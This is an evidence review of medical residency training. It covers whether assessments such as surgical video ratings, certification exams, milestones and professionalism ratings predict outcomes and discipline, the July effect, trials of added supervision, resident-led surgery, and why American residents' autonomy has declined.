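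A letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that bypass technique is fairly standard and that the finding might not hold for other operations. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues tested a similar question in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (2016), comparing 20 surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes most of the stomach and leaves a narrow tube. Complication rates were 5.7 percent for the top-rated quarter of surgeons, 6.4 percent for the middle half and 5.5 percent for the bottom quarter. The top group was faster, at 76 minutes against 88 for the bottom group, but its complication rate was no lower. Varban and colleagues concluded that surgeons may need a separate assessment for each procedure.

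Another possible explanation is that sleeve gastrectomy is less technically demanding, so its complications may depend little on skill. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, had raters watch 25 surgeons perform the sleeve operation itself. Even these ratings didn't correlate significantly with overall complications, although a study of 25 surgeons can reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more.

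Repeat operations are more revealing because they often follow a technical mistake. In the 2019 study, surgeons rated in the top quarter for the sleeve operation reoperated on 0.24 percent of their sleeve patients, compared with 0.92 percent for those in the bottom quarter. In the 2016 study, ratings for the bypass did not correlate with reoperations after the sleeve. The groups are small, and the 2019 study tested several complications separately, but these results are the best evidence in the series that surgical skill is partly specific to the procedure.

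Whether skill ratings predict results also depends on which outcome is measured. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, found that ratings of surgeons' skill at gastric bypass did not predict how much weight their patients had lost a year later. Poor technique can make a leak more likely, but the patient's weight after healing depends on other things.

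### From one hospital to another

Many cardiac surgeons operate at more than one hospital in the same few months. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used this to separate what a surgeon carries with her from what she leaves behind. They counted how many operations she had recently done at the hospital where she was treating a patient, and how many elsewhere, and compared both numbers with patients' deaths. In simplified form:

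risk of death = *a* + *b* × (recent operations here) + *c* × (recent operations elsewhere) + the patient's own risk

If practice improves a surgeon's results wherever she operates, *b* and *c* should both be negative and about equal, but if it helps only at the hospital where she gets it, *c* should be close to zero while *b* is still negative. Huckman and Pisano found that surgeons' results at a hospital improved significantly with their recent volume there, but not with their volume at other hospitals. These results suggest that if a surgeon does 60 bypasses in three months at one hospital and ten at another, the 60 do little for her patients at the second.

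Huckman and Pisano suggest that a surgeon gets to know a hospital's assets, though they describe their evidence for this as preliminary in the abstract quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009). The idea is plausible because at her main hospital the surgeon knows which anesthetist reacts quickly to falling blood pressure, and the intensive care nurses know which changes she wants to hear about at night.

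But cause and effect may run the other way. Cardiologists who see that a surgeon does well at one hospital may send her more patients there. Her results would still differ between hospitals, but not because of extra practice. The second hospital may also call her in mainly for difficult cases, which would make her results there look worse unless the records include everything that made those cases difficult. And finding no significant effect of volume at other hospitals doesn't show that the effect is zero. It may be more surprising that volume mattered at any hospital, since most other studies of cardiac surgery from those years found little relation between a surgeon's own volume and her patients' outcomes except at very low volumes.

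This is limited evidence about residents. Huckman and Pisano measured the effect of extra operations on qualified surgeons, who still know how to sew a graft when they change hospitals. But a resident's attendings judge her while she works with nurses who know her and a pharmacist who catches her dosing errors. The performance they see depends partly on these colleagues, who won't be with her if she takes a job elsewhere. A hospital that hires her therefore has reason to watch her first cases, however good her references are.

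### From training to practice

The best direct comparison of training assessments comes from internal medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who treat hospital inpatients. It compares their milestone ratings from the end of residency, and their scores on the first certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), with the outcomes of about half a million hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people.

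Patients of doctors with higher exam scores were less likely to die or return to the hospital, but milestone ratings were not associated with these outcomes. According to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, even the milestone rating for medical knowledge, which is supposed to measure roughly what the exam does, showed no association.

Attendings had worked with these doctors for three years, and committees had met twice a year to discuss them, yet their ratings predicted patients' survival less well than a written exam did. But the exam covers hundreds of problems, so it gets around case specificity in a way that a month on the wards cannot. It also holds everyone to the same standard, whereas one program may give a 4 for performance that another would rate a 3. Its graders don't have to work with the candidates afterward, so they have less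 reason to be lenient.

ABIM sells the exam, and some of the researchers have worked for it, so it has an interest in the result. Its announcement, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), claims that you can "draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes. That claim is too strong for an observational study. Hospitalists usually take the patients who arrive on their shift, so they can't easily pick the healthier ones, but doctors with high scores may get jobs in better hospitals. The study also doesn't show that programs should stop using milestone ratings, which can help them decide what to teach a resident next month even if they don't predict her patients' deaths. Medical Xpress (2024) reports the researchers' view that the ratings can still help a program see how far a trainee has come.

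Exam scores also predict disciplinary action by state medical boards. *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training and Subsequent Disciplinary Action* (Papadakis, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) followed 66,171 doctors who entered internal medicine residencies between 1990 and 2000 and later became board certified. Those who scored more than two standard deviations below the mean on their first attempt at the exam were disciplined at a rate of 19.6 per 10,000 doctors a year. The rate fell with each higher band of scores, to 5.2 among doctors between one and two standard deviations above the mean. It was zero in the highest band, but that band had only 248 doctors, so we would expect only one or two cases anyway.

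Exam scores predicted discipline better for graduates of American and Canadian medical schools than for graduates of schools elsewhere. Each additional standard deviation was associated with a 35 percent lower risk of discipline in the first group, but only a 9 percent lower risk in the second. One possible explanation is that a doctor working in a second language may lose marks for reasons unrelated to her conduct.

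Practical exams can be useful, as well as written ones. Papadakis and colleagues cite two Canadian studies by Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues. One, from 2002, linked licensing exam scores to the quality of primary care. The other, from 2007, linked scores on a national clinical skills exam to complaints to medical regulators about the doctors.

Program directors' overall judgments have some predictive value. Papadakis and colleagues report that directors' ratings of a resident's competence correlated at 0.25 with ratings by fellow physicians, about as strongly as scores on two of Iowa's stations correlated with each other. Because both sets of ratings are opinions, the correlation may partly reflect how likable a doctor is.

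### Predicting misconduct

Supervisors put great weight on whether a trainee is conscientious and honest, and studies of discipline offer some evidence that they are right to. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) is a case-control study, which starts with the outcome and looks backward. It compared 235 graduates of three medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 graduates of the same schools and roughly the same years who had no disciplinary record. Staff who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to searched the student files for negative comments about behavior.

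Unprofessional behavior in medical school was on record for 92 of the disciplined doctors (39.1 percent) and 90 of the others (19.2 percent). The odds of having such a record were 92 to 143 in the disciplined group and 90 to 379 in the comparison group, for an odds ratio of 2.7. Adjusting for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses raised the ratio to 3.0.

Irresponsibility, which included unreliable attendance at clinic and failing to follow up on patient care, was the strongest warning sign. Twenty disciplined doctors had three or more such remarks in their files, compared with four doctors in the comparison group. The adjusted odds ratio was 8.5, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 40. Students who argued with criticism or wouldn't accept it were also disciplined more often later.

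In the study, 92 of the 182 doctors with a negative comment in their student file, about half, later faced discipline. A dean who finds such a comment can't use that figure as her student's risk, because the researchers deliberately filled a third of their sample with disciplined doctors. To estimate the risk, she also needs the base rate, which is how common discipline is among all doctors.

In the 2008 cohort, boards disciplined about 1 percent of the doctors over 17 years. Applying that rate to 10,000 graduates, with the percentages from the 2005 study, gives the following:

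| | Record of unprofessional behavior | No record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later disciplined | 39 | 61 | 100 |
| Never disciplined | 1,901 | 7,999 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,940 | 8,060 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,940 graduates with a record, 39 later face discipline, or 2.0 percent, compared with 0.8 percent of those without one. Graduates with a record are more than twice as likely to be disciplined, but a dean who predicts discipline for all of them will still be wrong 98 times in 100. This is because so few doctors are ever disciplined that they are far outnumbered by the fifth of other doctors who also have a record.

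The same calculation works for any warning sign. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of disciplined doctors who had the sign and *f* the share of other doctors who had it, the chance that a doctor with the sign will face discipline is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *s* at 0.391 and *f* at 0.192, the chance would rise to just under 10 percent if the base rate were 5 percent. The dean would be right half the time only if boards disciplined a third of all doctors.

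The 2008 study allows a check because it followed a cohort of residents forward from training, so its rates need no adjustment for an artificial sample. Program directors rated residents' professionalism each year on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers counted 4 or below as low. Boards later disciplined 68 of the 3,184 residents with a low rating, or 2.1 percent, compared with 0.9 percent of the rest. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups over time, was 1.7 after adjustment.

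If programs had dismissed every resident with a low rating, for each doctor who was later disciplined they would have lost 46 who never were. They would also have kept 570 of the 638 doctors whom boards eventually disciplined. Papadakis and colleagues therefore call unprofessional behavior a weak signal and argue against using it to screen residents or dismiss them for fear of later discipline. Talking with low-rated residents and supervising them more closely is easier to justify, because it does little harm to the roughly 98% who would never be disciplined.

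Some of those 98 may have treated patients badly without being disciplined, because boards mostly catch flagrant behavior. Others may have improved because someone confronted them about the low rating, in which case the warning was correct and worked. Discipline is also an imperfect measure of harm to patients. In the cohort, 138 of the 638 doctors were disciplined for things such as missing continuing education courses, and only about a third of cases directly concerned the quality or safety of care. Boards cited incompetence or impairment in 11 cases.

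### Why a real relation can look weak

Researchers can follow into practice only the people who got there. If a program dismisses its worst residents, nobody finds out how badly they would have treated patients, and the remaining residents differ less from one another. Statisticians call this range restriction. Let *r* be the correlation between a rating and later performance among everyone who starts residency, and *u* the spread of ratings among those who finish, as a fraction of the spread at the start. If the relation is linear and equally tight throughout, the correlation among those who finish is

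*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* is 0.50 and the spread has fallen by half, researchers will find a correlation of only 0.28.

The 2008 cohort left out residents who never became certified. ABIM's *Internal medicine residents who never certify* (2016) reports that these doctors are more likely than certified ones to face discipline. The cohort also left out 109 doctors whom boards had disciplined before or during residency. Both exclusions probably made low ratings look less informative than they were.

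Measurement error lowers the observed correlation further, multiplying it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the rating has a reliability of 0.70 and the measure of later performance 0.60, the correlation of 0.28 falls to 0.18. Patient outcomes are especially noisy measures of a doctor's performance, since whether a patient survives pneumonia depends mostly on age, lung health and nursing care. Hospitals may also assign their sickest patients to their best doctors, which can make those doctors look average.

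People can use these explanations to excuse almost any disappointing result from an assessment they like. In the study by Gray and colleagues, though, noisy outcomes can't explain why only the exam predicted deaths, because the exam and the milestones were compared using the same doctors, patients and deaths. The problem must be in the ratings, which may be unreliable, bunched too closely together, or too different from one program to the next. Or attendings may be rating qualities that matter less to a patient's survival than they believe.

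### Which assessments predict what

| Assessment | What it predicts | What it fails to predict, or does so poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on one case | Very little by itself | Performance on the next case |
| Peers' ratings of an operation on video | Complications of gastric bypass, reoperations after sleeve gastrectomy | Complications of a related operation, later weight loss |
| Certification exam in internal medicine | Deaths, readmissions and discipline | Discipline of graduates of foreign schools |
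| Milestone ratings in internal medicine | – | Deaths and readmissions |
| Low professionalism ratings or comments | A higher rate of discipline in the group | Which individuals boards will discipline |

This evidence doesn't support replacing a program's attendings with an exam. In the cohort, professionalism ratings and exam scores each predicted disciplinary action even when the researchers controlled for the other, so the directors had noticed something that the exam didn't measure. The exam also can't show whether a surgeon has steady hands or will answer her phone at night.

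None of these studies tested an entrustment decision. Attendings may be better at deciding whether to trust a resident with a particular task than at filling in milestones, as the anesthetists in Australia and New Zealand seemed to be when asked whether they could leave the room. To find out, researchers would have to compare graduates' entrustment levels for a procedure with their results once they perform it on their own.

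## Are patients harmed when trainees treat them, and does closer supervision help?

A program can misjudge its residents without much harm to patients, as long as somebody catches the residents' mistakes in time. Researchers can't test this directly, because no hospital would let them assign sick people to unsupervised beginners. Instead, they have studied how patients fare when new residents arrive each summer, when an attending joins a team that could already call one for help, and when a resident leads an operation.

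### New residents every July

Around July 1, the most experienced residents in an American teaching hospital leave, new graduates arrive, and many of those who stay move up to a more senior role. The doctors on the wards are then less experienced on average, and fewer of them know how the hospital works. Doctors call the harm they expect from this changeover the "July effect", or the "killing season" in Britain, where the changeover happens in August.

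Researchers can't simply compare July with May, because illness varies with the season. Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues, in *Reassessing the July Effect*, provide an example. At urban teaching hospitals, the odds that a pneumonia patient would be back within 30 days were 9 percent higher for admissions in July and August than for the rest of the year. That looks like the work of new residents until one sees that the odds rose by 12 percent at urban hospitals that don't teach. A better method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

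effect of new residents = (change at teaching hospitals) − (change at non-teaching hospitals)

This works if both kinds of hospital would have changed equally without the new residents.

*July Effect* (Young, Ranji and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 39 studies and concluded that deaths rise at the yearly changeover of trainees. Only 6 of the 27 studies that reported deaths found a significant increase, but 5 of those 6 were among the 11 with better methods. In those five, the risk of death rose by 4 to 12 percent or the odds of death by 8 to 34 percent, depending on which measure the study used. Seven of 19 studies found that hospitals also became less efficient, for example by keeping patients longer. The evidence on complications and errors was weaker and inconsistent.

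Zogg and colleagues reviewed 113 studies published through 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled 56 comparisons of deaths and got an odds ratio of 1.01 (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.05). For major complications the ratio was also 1.01 (0.99 to 1.04). When they excluded the weakest studies, the ratio for deaths changed only slightly, to 1.02 (0.96 to 1.08).

Study size partly explains why better studies found an effect in one review but not in the other. Young and colleagues counted how many studies had significant results, which large studies are more likely to produce. By their calculation, it takes about 48,000 patients to detect a 10 percent rise in deaths when 2.7 percent of patients normally die. The 16 weaker studies averaged about 21,000 patients, so most of them would probably have missed such a rise. Zogg and colleagues pooled effect sizes, which avoids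 this problem, and they had another decade of research to draw on. But they also stress that 92 of their 113 studies found no July effect, and that count has the same weakness as Young's.

The pooled result makes a large average effect very unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. If 2.7 percent of patients normally die, an odds ratio of 1.05 means about 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 admissions. No single hospital would notice that, but it would add up to 1,300 extra deaths in a million admissions.

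### The sickest patients

An average over all patients can also hide harm to a few of them. Jena and colleagues (2013) compared heart attack patients admitted in May and July from 2002 to 2008, at 98 hospitals that did a lot of teaching and 1,353 that did little or none. They separated the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk of death from the rest. These are the adjusted percentages who died:

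| Patients | Hospitals | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Teaching-intensive | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| High risk | Other | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Lower risk | Teaching-intensive | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Lower risk | Other | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Among high-risk patients, the death rate rose from May to July by 3.9 percentage points at the teaching hospitals and by 0.3 at the others. The difference is 3.6 points, or about one extra death for every 28 such patients. The teaching hospitals had a lower death rate than the others in May, and by July they had lost that advantage but were no worse than the others.

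Medical Xpress (2013) quotes an explanation that a small error or slight delay can be devastating for someone who is already severely ill. A healthier patient usually survives it. If so, studies that combine all patients will tend to miss the effect. With a quarter of patients at high risk, the figures above imply a rise of only about 0.8 points across all heart attack patients at the teaching hospitals, and heart attacks are a small part of what a hospital treats. In one study in the review by Young and colleagues, deaths rose at the changeover after complex heart operations but not after simple bypasses, which fits this explanation.

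The heart attack result may still be a fluke. In *The July Effect That Wasn't*, the blogger nickmark objects that the difference is no longer significant when July is compared with June, that August was among the safest months, and that the researchers didn't correct for making 24 comparisons. The August result is the hardest to explain, because interns don't learn to treat heart attacks in four weeks. A 2023 study that nickmark cites found no July effect in 1.3 million heart attack admissions, but its main result covers all heart attack patients together, so it doesn't rule out harm to the sickest quarter. Harm to very sick patients remains plausible but unconfirmed.

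### Who makes up for the beginners?

We would expect new doctors to make more mistakes than the doctors they replace. Zogg and colleagues found four studies in which medication errors, near misses or other undesirable events were more common early in the training year. Studies of errors tend to be poor, but we would expect more errors without more deaths if other people were catching the errors. Zogg and colleagues mention closer attention from senior staff, help from nurses and greater caution among the trainees themselves.

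Hospitals try to compensate. Young and colleagues know of programs that put their best attendings on the wards in July or change their rounds to watch new doctors more closely. Few researchers recorded these changes. Twenty-eight of the 39 studies in the review didn't specify whether an attending was in the hospital around the clock, and only one adjusted its statistics for the level of supervision. nickmark describes a 2005 paper by the economists Huckman and Barro in which deaths rose at hospitals with a moderate amount of teaching but not at those with the most, where Huckman and Barro suggested closer supervision had limited the disruption. The difference could also be due to chance, since they compared many groups.

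Trainees who start in July may be new to the hospital as well as inexperienced. One study in Young and colleagues' review found that undesirable events were as common among fifth-year trainees who were new to the hospital as among interns. Even a skilled doctor may do worse in an unfamiliar hospital, as the heart surgeons in Huckman and Pisano's study did. A nurse who knows where the equipment is might fix that problem, but more medical teaching wouldn't.

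### Attendings on ward rounds

The July studies can't separate the effects of supervision and inexperience, because both change in July. A randomized trial can vary only the supervision. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) ran such a trial on a general medical service at Massachusetts General Hospital, with 22 attendings and 188 internal medicine residents (*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*).

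The trial studied work rounds, on which the team goes from patient to patient and decides what to do that day. In a randomized crossover, each attending provided both increased and standard supervision, at different times. Under increased supervision, the attending joined the residents' rounds on patients who were already in the hospital. Under standard supervision, the attending was available but did not join them. The trial compared each attending with herself, so differences between strict and relaxed attendings don't distort the result.

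Errors were not significantly less common when the attendings joined rounds. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increased attending supervision may not reduce medical errors* reports that interns spoke less on those rounds. An attending who joins to find out how an intern thinks may therefore hear less of the intern's reasoning. Residents also reported feeling less efficient and less autonomous, but that doesn't show they learned less.

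A trial with 22 attendings could easily have missed a modest fall in errors. It had almost no chance of detecting a change in deaths, since Young and colleagues calculate that this takes tens of thousands of patients, far more than one service admits in nine months. The trial also covered patients whom the team already knew, and who had usually been diagnosed and started on treatment. Ciarkowski, a hospitalist in Utah who summarized the trial, points out that it took place at a single center whose program emphasizes autonomy. Residents there may be unusually good at working without an attending present. According to Medindia's *Link between resident physicians work hours and patient safety studied*, the trial ran from September to June, so it missed the interns' first two months, when an attending on rounds might help most.

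### An intensivist in the building at night

Patients in intensive care are sicker and an hour's delay does more harm, so the attending's presence should matter more. *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested this for a year in a 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Three residents covered the unit every night. In some weeks, an intensivist (an attending who specializes in critical care) was also there from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the residents could phone the daytime intensivists and the critical care fellows at home.

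Kerlin and colleagues randomized whole weeks instead of single nights, because many patients stay for several nights and would otherwise have had both arrangements. They also planned the randomization around the daytime intensivists' two-week rotations, so that an especially good daytime team wouldn't make one arrangement look better. Of 352 nights, 175 were meant to have an intensivist and 166 did.

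The main outcome was how long patients stayed in intensive care. Among 1,598 patients, those admitted on nights with an intensivist left at 0.98 times the rate of those admitted on other nights (95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 1.09), which is practically no difference. Their relative risk of dying in the unit was 1.07 (0.90 to 1.28). Readmissions, deaths in the hospital and the other outcomes didn't differ significantly either, and the results were similar for patients who arrived at night.

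Kerlin and colleagues designed the trial to have an 86 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent faster rate of discharge. It was much less informative about deaths. About 18 percent of the patients died in the unit. At that rate, a relative risk of 0.90 would mean one fewer death per 56 patients, a benefit for which many hospitals would pay for a night intensivist. A relative risk of 1.28 would mean one more death per 20 patients. The trial's results rule out neither possibility.

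The residents also had support in the control weeks, when the unit expected them to discuss every new admission and every critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour, by phone or in person. The trial therefore compared direct supervision with a demanding form of indirect supervision. The intensivist on the phone had also been treating these patients all day, whereas the one in the building took them over for the night and typically worked no more than one such night a week. Her lesser familiarity with the patients may have offset the benefit of her presence. And because new residents arrived in July and the trial ended on September 11, only about ten weeks of it tested the arrangement with beginners.

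An earlier comparison that Kerlin and colleagues describe suggests that extra supervision may help where experts are not already routinely involved. In 22 American units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients during the day, mortality was lower in those with a night intensivist. In 27 units where intensivists were always involved by day, mortality was no lower with a night intensivist. Nobody randomized these units, and hospitals that pay for a night intensivist may be better in other ways. But it makes sense that a patient benefits more from seeing a first expert than from seeing a second.

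### When a resident leads the operation

Surgery seems to offer a simpler comparison, because an attending operates on some patients and lets a resident operate on others, and one can count the complications in each group. *Examining the Applicability of Surgical Coaching Rules for Resident Autonomy* compared outcomes for 2,000 operations at a remote hospital. Some had both an attending and a resident at the table, and others were mainly done by a resident. The attendings' patients had more wound complications, second operations and deaths than the residents' patients, none of whom died.

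The researchers suggest that involving residents may even improve results, but a simpler explanation is that the attendings gave the residents the easier patients. The attendings' patients had more coexisting illnesses, and the mix of operations was different. A good supervisor selects patients this way on purpose. Whatever makes an attending willing to hand over an operation, such as a healthy patient, straightforward anatomy or a resident she knows to be careful, also makes a good outcome more likely.

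*Resident Involvement in Hip Arthroscopy Procedures Does Not Affect Short-Term Surgical Outcomes* mentions a theory that residents get the riskier "teaching cases" because academic hospitals attract sicker patients. But in the 626 keyhole hip operations it studied, the patients whose surgery involved a resident were younger and healthier than the others.

Researchers try to remove such differences by matching. They use patients' recorded features, such as age and heart disease, to estimate how likely each patient was to get a resident. Then they pair each patient who got a resident with one who was just as likely to get one but didn't. In the hip study, matching removed almost every recorded difference, and complications, reoperations and readmissions were then similar with and without a resident. We can learn little about autonomy from this, though, because a resident who only held the camera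 counts as involved.

*Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led* cardiac surgery compared 803 heart operations that senior residents actually led with operations by consultants. The operations were matched on the risk factors in EuroSCORE II, a standard score for predicting death after heart surgery. Deaths, complications and long-term survival were similar in the two groups.

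Matching removes only the differences that somebody recorded. A consultant may see on a scan that a patient's arteries are small and badly calcified, and decide to operate herself. If the risk score doesn't include the condition of the arteries, that patient looks identical to one with good arteries. Suppose a thousand patients have the same recorded risk, but the consultant can see that 200 of them will be difficult and operates on all of those herself.

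| Surgeon | Easy patients | Difficult patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 500, of whom 2% die | None | 10 | 2% |
| Attending | 300, of whom 1% die | 200, of whom 6% die | 15 | 3% |

The resident looks safer than the attending, even though an easy patient is twice as likely to die when she operates. Matching patients on recorded risk wouldn't change this result, because they all have the same recorded risk. The comparison can be skewed further when a resident tears a vessel and the attending has to take over, because the hospital may list the case as the attending's.

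Some comparisons are also too small to be conclusive. *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction* compared complex hernia repairs by surgical fellows and faculty and found no significant difference in readmissions after adjustment. Yet the odds of readmission for senior professors' patients were 0.41 times those for fellows' patients, with an interval from 0.13 to 1.27, so the true difference could be a large advantage for the professors or a modest one for the fellows. Fellows' patients were also more likely to need an unplanned return to the operating room. The researchers nevertheless present their findings as reassurance for attendings who want to give trainees more autonomy.

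A fairer test would include only patients whom the attending would let either a resident or an attending operate on. Researchers would randomly assign each patient to one or the other, and count the result under the assigned surgeon even if the attending took over. The test would not show how residents do with patients whom no attending would hand to them, but a program doesn't need to know that to decide who should operate on the others.

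The existing comparisons are still useful because they test whether attendings choose well. A good result for the residents' patients means that the attendings picked suitable patients and residents, and stepped in when they had to. This tests entrustment more closely than anything in the milestone studies does, but it doesn't test what residents could safely do if attendings stopped making these choices.

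### Mistakes that somebody catches

Most of this evidence suggests that, on average, treatment by trainees causes little extra harm to patients in teaching hospitals. Harm is low partly because trainees are supervised, so these results don't show that attendings could safely supervise less, even though Finn and colleagues and Kerlin and colleagues found no benefit from supervising more.

Suppose the residents on a ward make 10 dangerous mistakes per 1,000 patients in June, and attendings, nurses and pharmacists catch 8 of them. In July the new residents make 20, but the staff check beginners more carefully and catch 18. Two mistakes per 1,000 patients get through in both months, so a researcher comparing the two months would correctly report no July effect. If the July residents were supervised only as closely as the June ones, with 80 percent of mistakes caught instead of 90, four would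 get through, and with no checking all 20 would.

The trials can't fill this gap, because both added supervision to teams that already had an attending within reach. The evidence on very light supervision is mostly trainees' own reports, such as those of the overwhelmed residents in the review by Wiese and colleagues. In the British survey cited there, trainees with heavy workloads were also more likely to feel forced to work beyond their competence and to have concerns about patient safety. These reports are good reasons to expect harm, but we can't tell from them how much supervision a hospital could remove before patients were harmed.

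A hospital with strong indirect supervision can reasonably hesitate to put an attending on every round or in every unit at night. It would be paying for a benefit that nobody has yet measured, and residents would have less room to make decisions. A hospital that wants to reduce supervision needs its own evidence. It could loosen supervision for one task at a time and count the errors that nurses and pharmacists intercept. If the change were unsafe, those errors would rise long before there were enough deaths to notice.

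## Why have American residents lost autonomy, and are graduates less ready?

American hospitals have mostly been tightening supervision, and surgery has the clearest record of it. Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, which the federal government runs for veterans, record whether the attending scrubbed for an operation, meaning washed and gowned to take part. UroToday's *AUA 2022* (2022) reports a study of 127,757 operations that compared urology with general surgery in these hospitals from 2004 to 2019. The table shows the percentage of each specialty's operations by who did them. The general surgery figures in the second row and the urology figures in the third come from subtracting the reported shares from 100.

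| Who operated | General surgery, 2004 | General surgery, 2019 | Urology, 2004 | Urology, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, attending not scrubbed | 15 | 5 | 31 | 19 |
| Attending and resident together | 68 | 63 | 33 | 47 |
| Attending without a resident | 17 | 32 | 35 | 35 |

The share of operations that residents did without a scrubbed attending fell by two-thirds in general surgery and by two-fifths in urology. Urology residents still took part in about two-thirds of operations, but an attending scrubbed in with them more often. General surgery residents' participation fell from 83 percent of operations to 68 percent, so they lost some operations altogether.

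An attending who hasn't scrubbed may still be in the room, so residents weren't necessarily unsupervised in 2004. The mix of operations may also have shifted away from the simple ones surgeons usually hand over, which would lower the residents' share even if attendings trusted them as much as before. But a fall this large in both specialties probably reflects a real loss of independence.

### Limits on working hours

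In 1984 Libby Zion, an 18-year-old student, died in a New York hospital the morning after she was admitted. Two residents had treated her, and an attending had advised them by phone without seeing her. A grand jury criticized the residents' long hours and the lack of supervision. A state commission led by the physician Bertrand Bell recommended changes to both, and from 1989 New York limited residents to 80 hours a week and required attendings to supervise them more closely.

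The ACGME adopted a national 80-hour weekly limit in 2003. In 2011 it also limited first-year residents to 16 hours at a stretch. In 2017 it allowed them to work 24 hours again, plus up to four more to hand over their patients.

The case for these limits rests largely on laboratory studies of sleep loss. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* cites a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which residents' performance on a variety of tests fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. That is a large effect, but a tired resident on a ward has nurses and colleagues to catch her mistakes, and shorter shifts mean more patients pass from one doctor to another.

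The iCOMPARE trial tested the limits on shifts in 63 internal medicine programs during the 2015–2016 academic year. About half the programs followed the 2011 rules. The others kept the 80-hour week but could set their own shift lengths and time off between shifts. Silber, Bellini and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Safety Outcomes Under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, compared how the rate of patient deaths within 30 days changed in the two groups. They designed the trial to test whether flexible hours were worse by more than one percentage point.

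Mortality fell from 12.6 to 12.5 percent in the flexible programs and from 12.7 to 12.2 percent in the standard ones. The drop was therefore 0.4 points smaller in the flexible programs, a difference that could easily be chance. Silber and colleagues' conclusion that flexibility did not adversely affect mortality is generous, because the upper confidence limit of 0.93 points is compatible with as many as nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The trial did not establish that flexible programs were no worse on readmissions within 30 days or on long hospital stays.

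Interns in the flexible programs slept about ten minutes less a day than the other interns (6.85 hours versus 7.03). They were not much sleepier, but the alertness test was inconclusive. According to *Pediatric resident's perception of night float system compared to 24 hours system*, trainees in the two groups were about equally satisfied with the balance between education and work.

It is less clear whether the 80-hour limit greatly reduced the number of operations surgical residents do. Sellers and colleagues report that graduating residents were doing 20 to 25 percent fewer cases than a decade before. But *Are Graduating Surgical Residents Ready for Practice?* (Lazar, Lin and Johnson, 2026) cites a review in which 11 studies found that the limits had a neutral or positive effect on the number of operations and 7 found a negative one. As with the July effect, counting studies can't rule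 out a modest loss.

Work-hour limits are a poor explanation for residents' declining independence in the VA. The 80-hour week took effect the year before the VA records begin and did not change while independence kept falling. The 2011 rule shortened shifts for first-year residents, who seldom operate without an attending anyway.

Residents also spend many of their permitted hours at a computer. Lazar and colleagues cite a study in which documentation and other work in electronic records took up 30 percent of an 80-hour week, or 24 hours. Second-year residents had the highest median, at 28.9 hours. Residents who spent more time on records tended to log fewer operations, but the correlation was only −0.2, so time on records accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in operations logged. A program could still give residents more time in the operating room, without longer hours, by hiring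 someone else to schedule appointments and track down old records.

### Billing, lawsuits and slow operations

Medicare pays hospitals separately for training residents. Since 1996, an attending has had to be present for the key portions of a resident's operation to bill Medicare for it. At the time the rule took effect, federal auditors were examining teaching hospitals' bills, and some hospitals had to pay back large sums. If an attending stayed in her office while a resident removed a gallbladder, the hospital could now lose her fee and be accused of fraud.

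The billing rule gives attendings a strong reason to be in the room, but it doesn't require them to hold the instruments. An attending who only watches can still bill. The rule is therefore a better explanation for why residents work alone less often than for why attendings take over.

Fear of lawsuits also leads attendings to give residents less autonomy. If an operation goes wrong, the attending would rather tell a jury that she did it herself than that she let a trainee try. Sellers and colleagues list risk management among the concerns behind closer supervision, and the emergency attendings interviewed by Santen and colleagues stepped in sooner when a family seemed likely to complain.

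Residents at VA hospitals didn't keep much of their independence either, even though the VA doesn't bill Medicare for its patients' care and a patient who sues over that care sues the government instead of the doctor. This suggests that billing and liability aren't the main causes. The rules could still matter indirectly, because many VA surgeons also work at university hospitals and may bring their habits with them, but there is probably another cause too.

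One possible reason residents have lost autonomy is that they operate slowly, so a hospital that wants to fit in another patient that day has a reason to let the attending operate instead. Sellers and colleagues describe a rotation in which chief residents (those in their final year) began operations with only a junior resident to help, and the attending supervised the critical part. Patients who had an appendix or gallbladder removed did about as well as usual, but operations took 22 minutes longer on average, which adds up to nearly an hour and a half over four operations.

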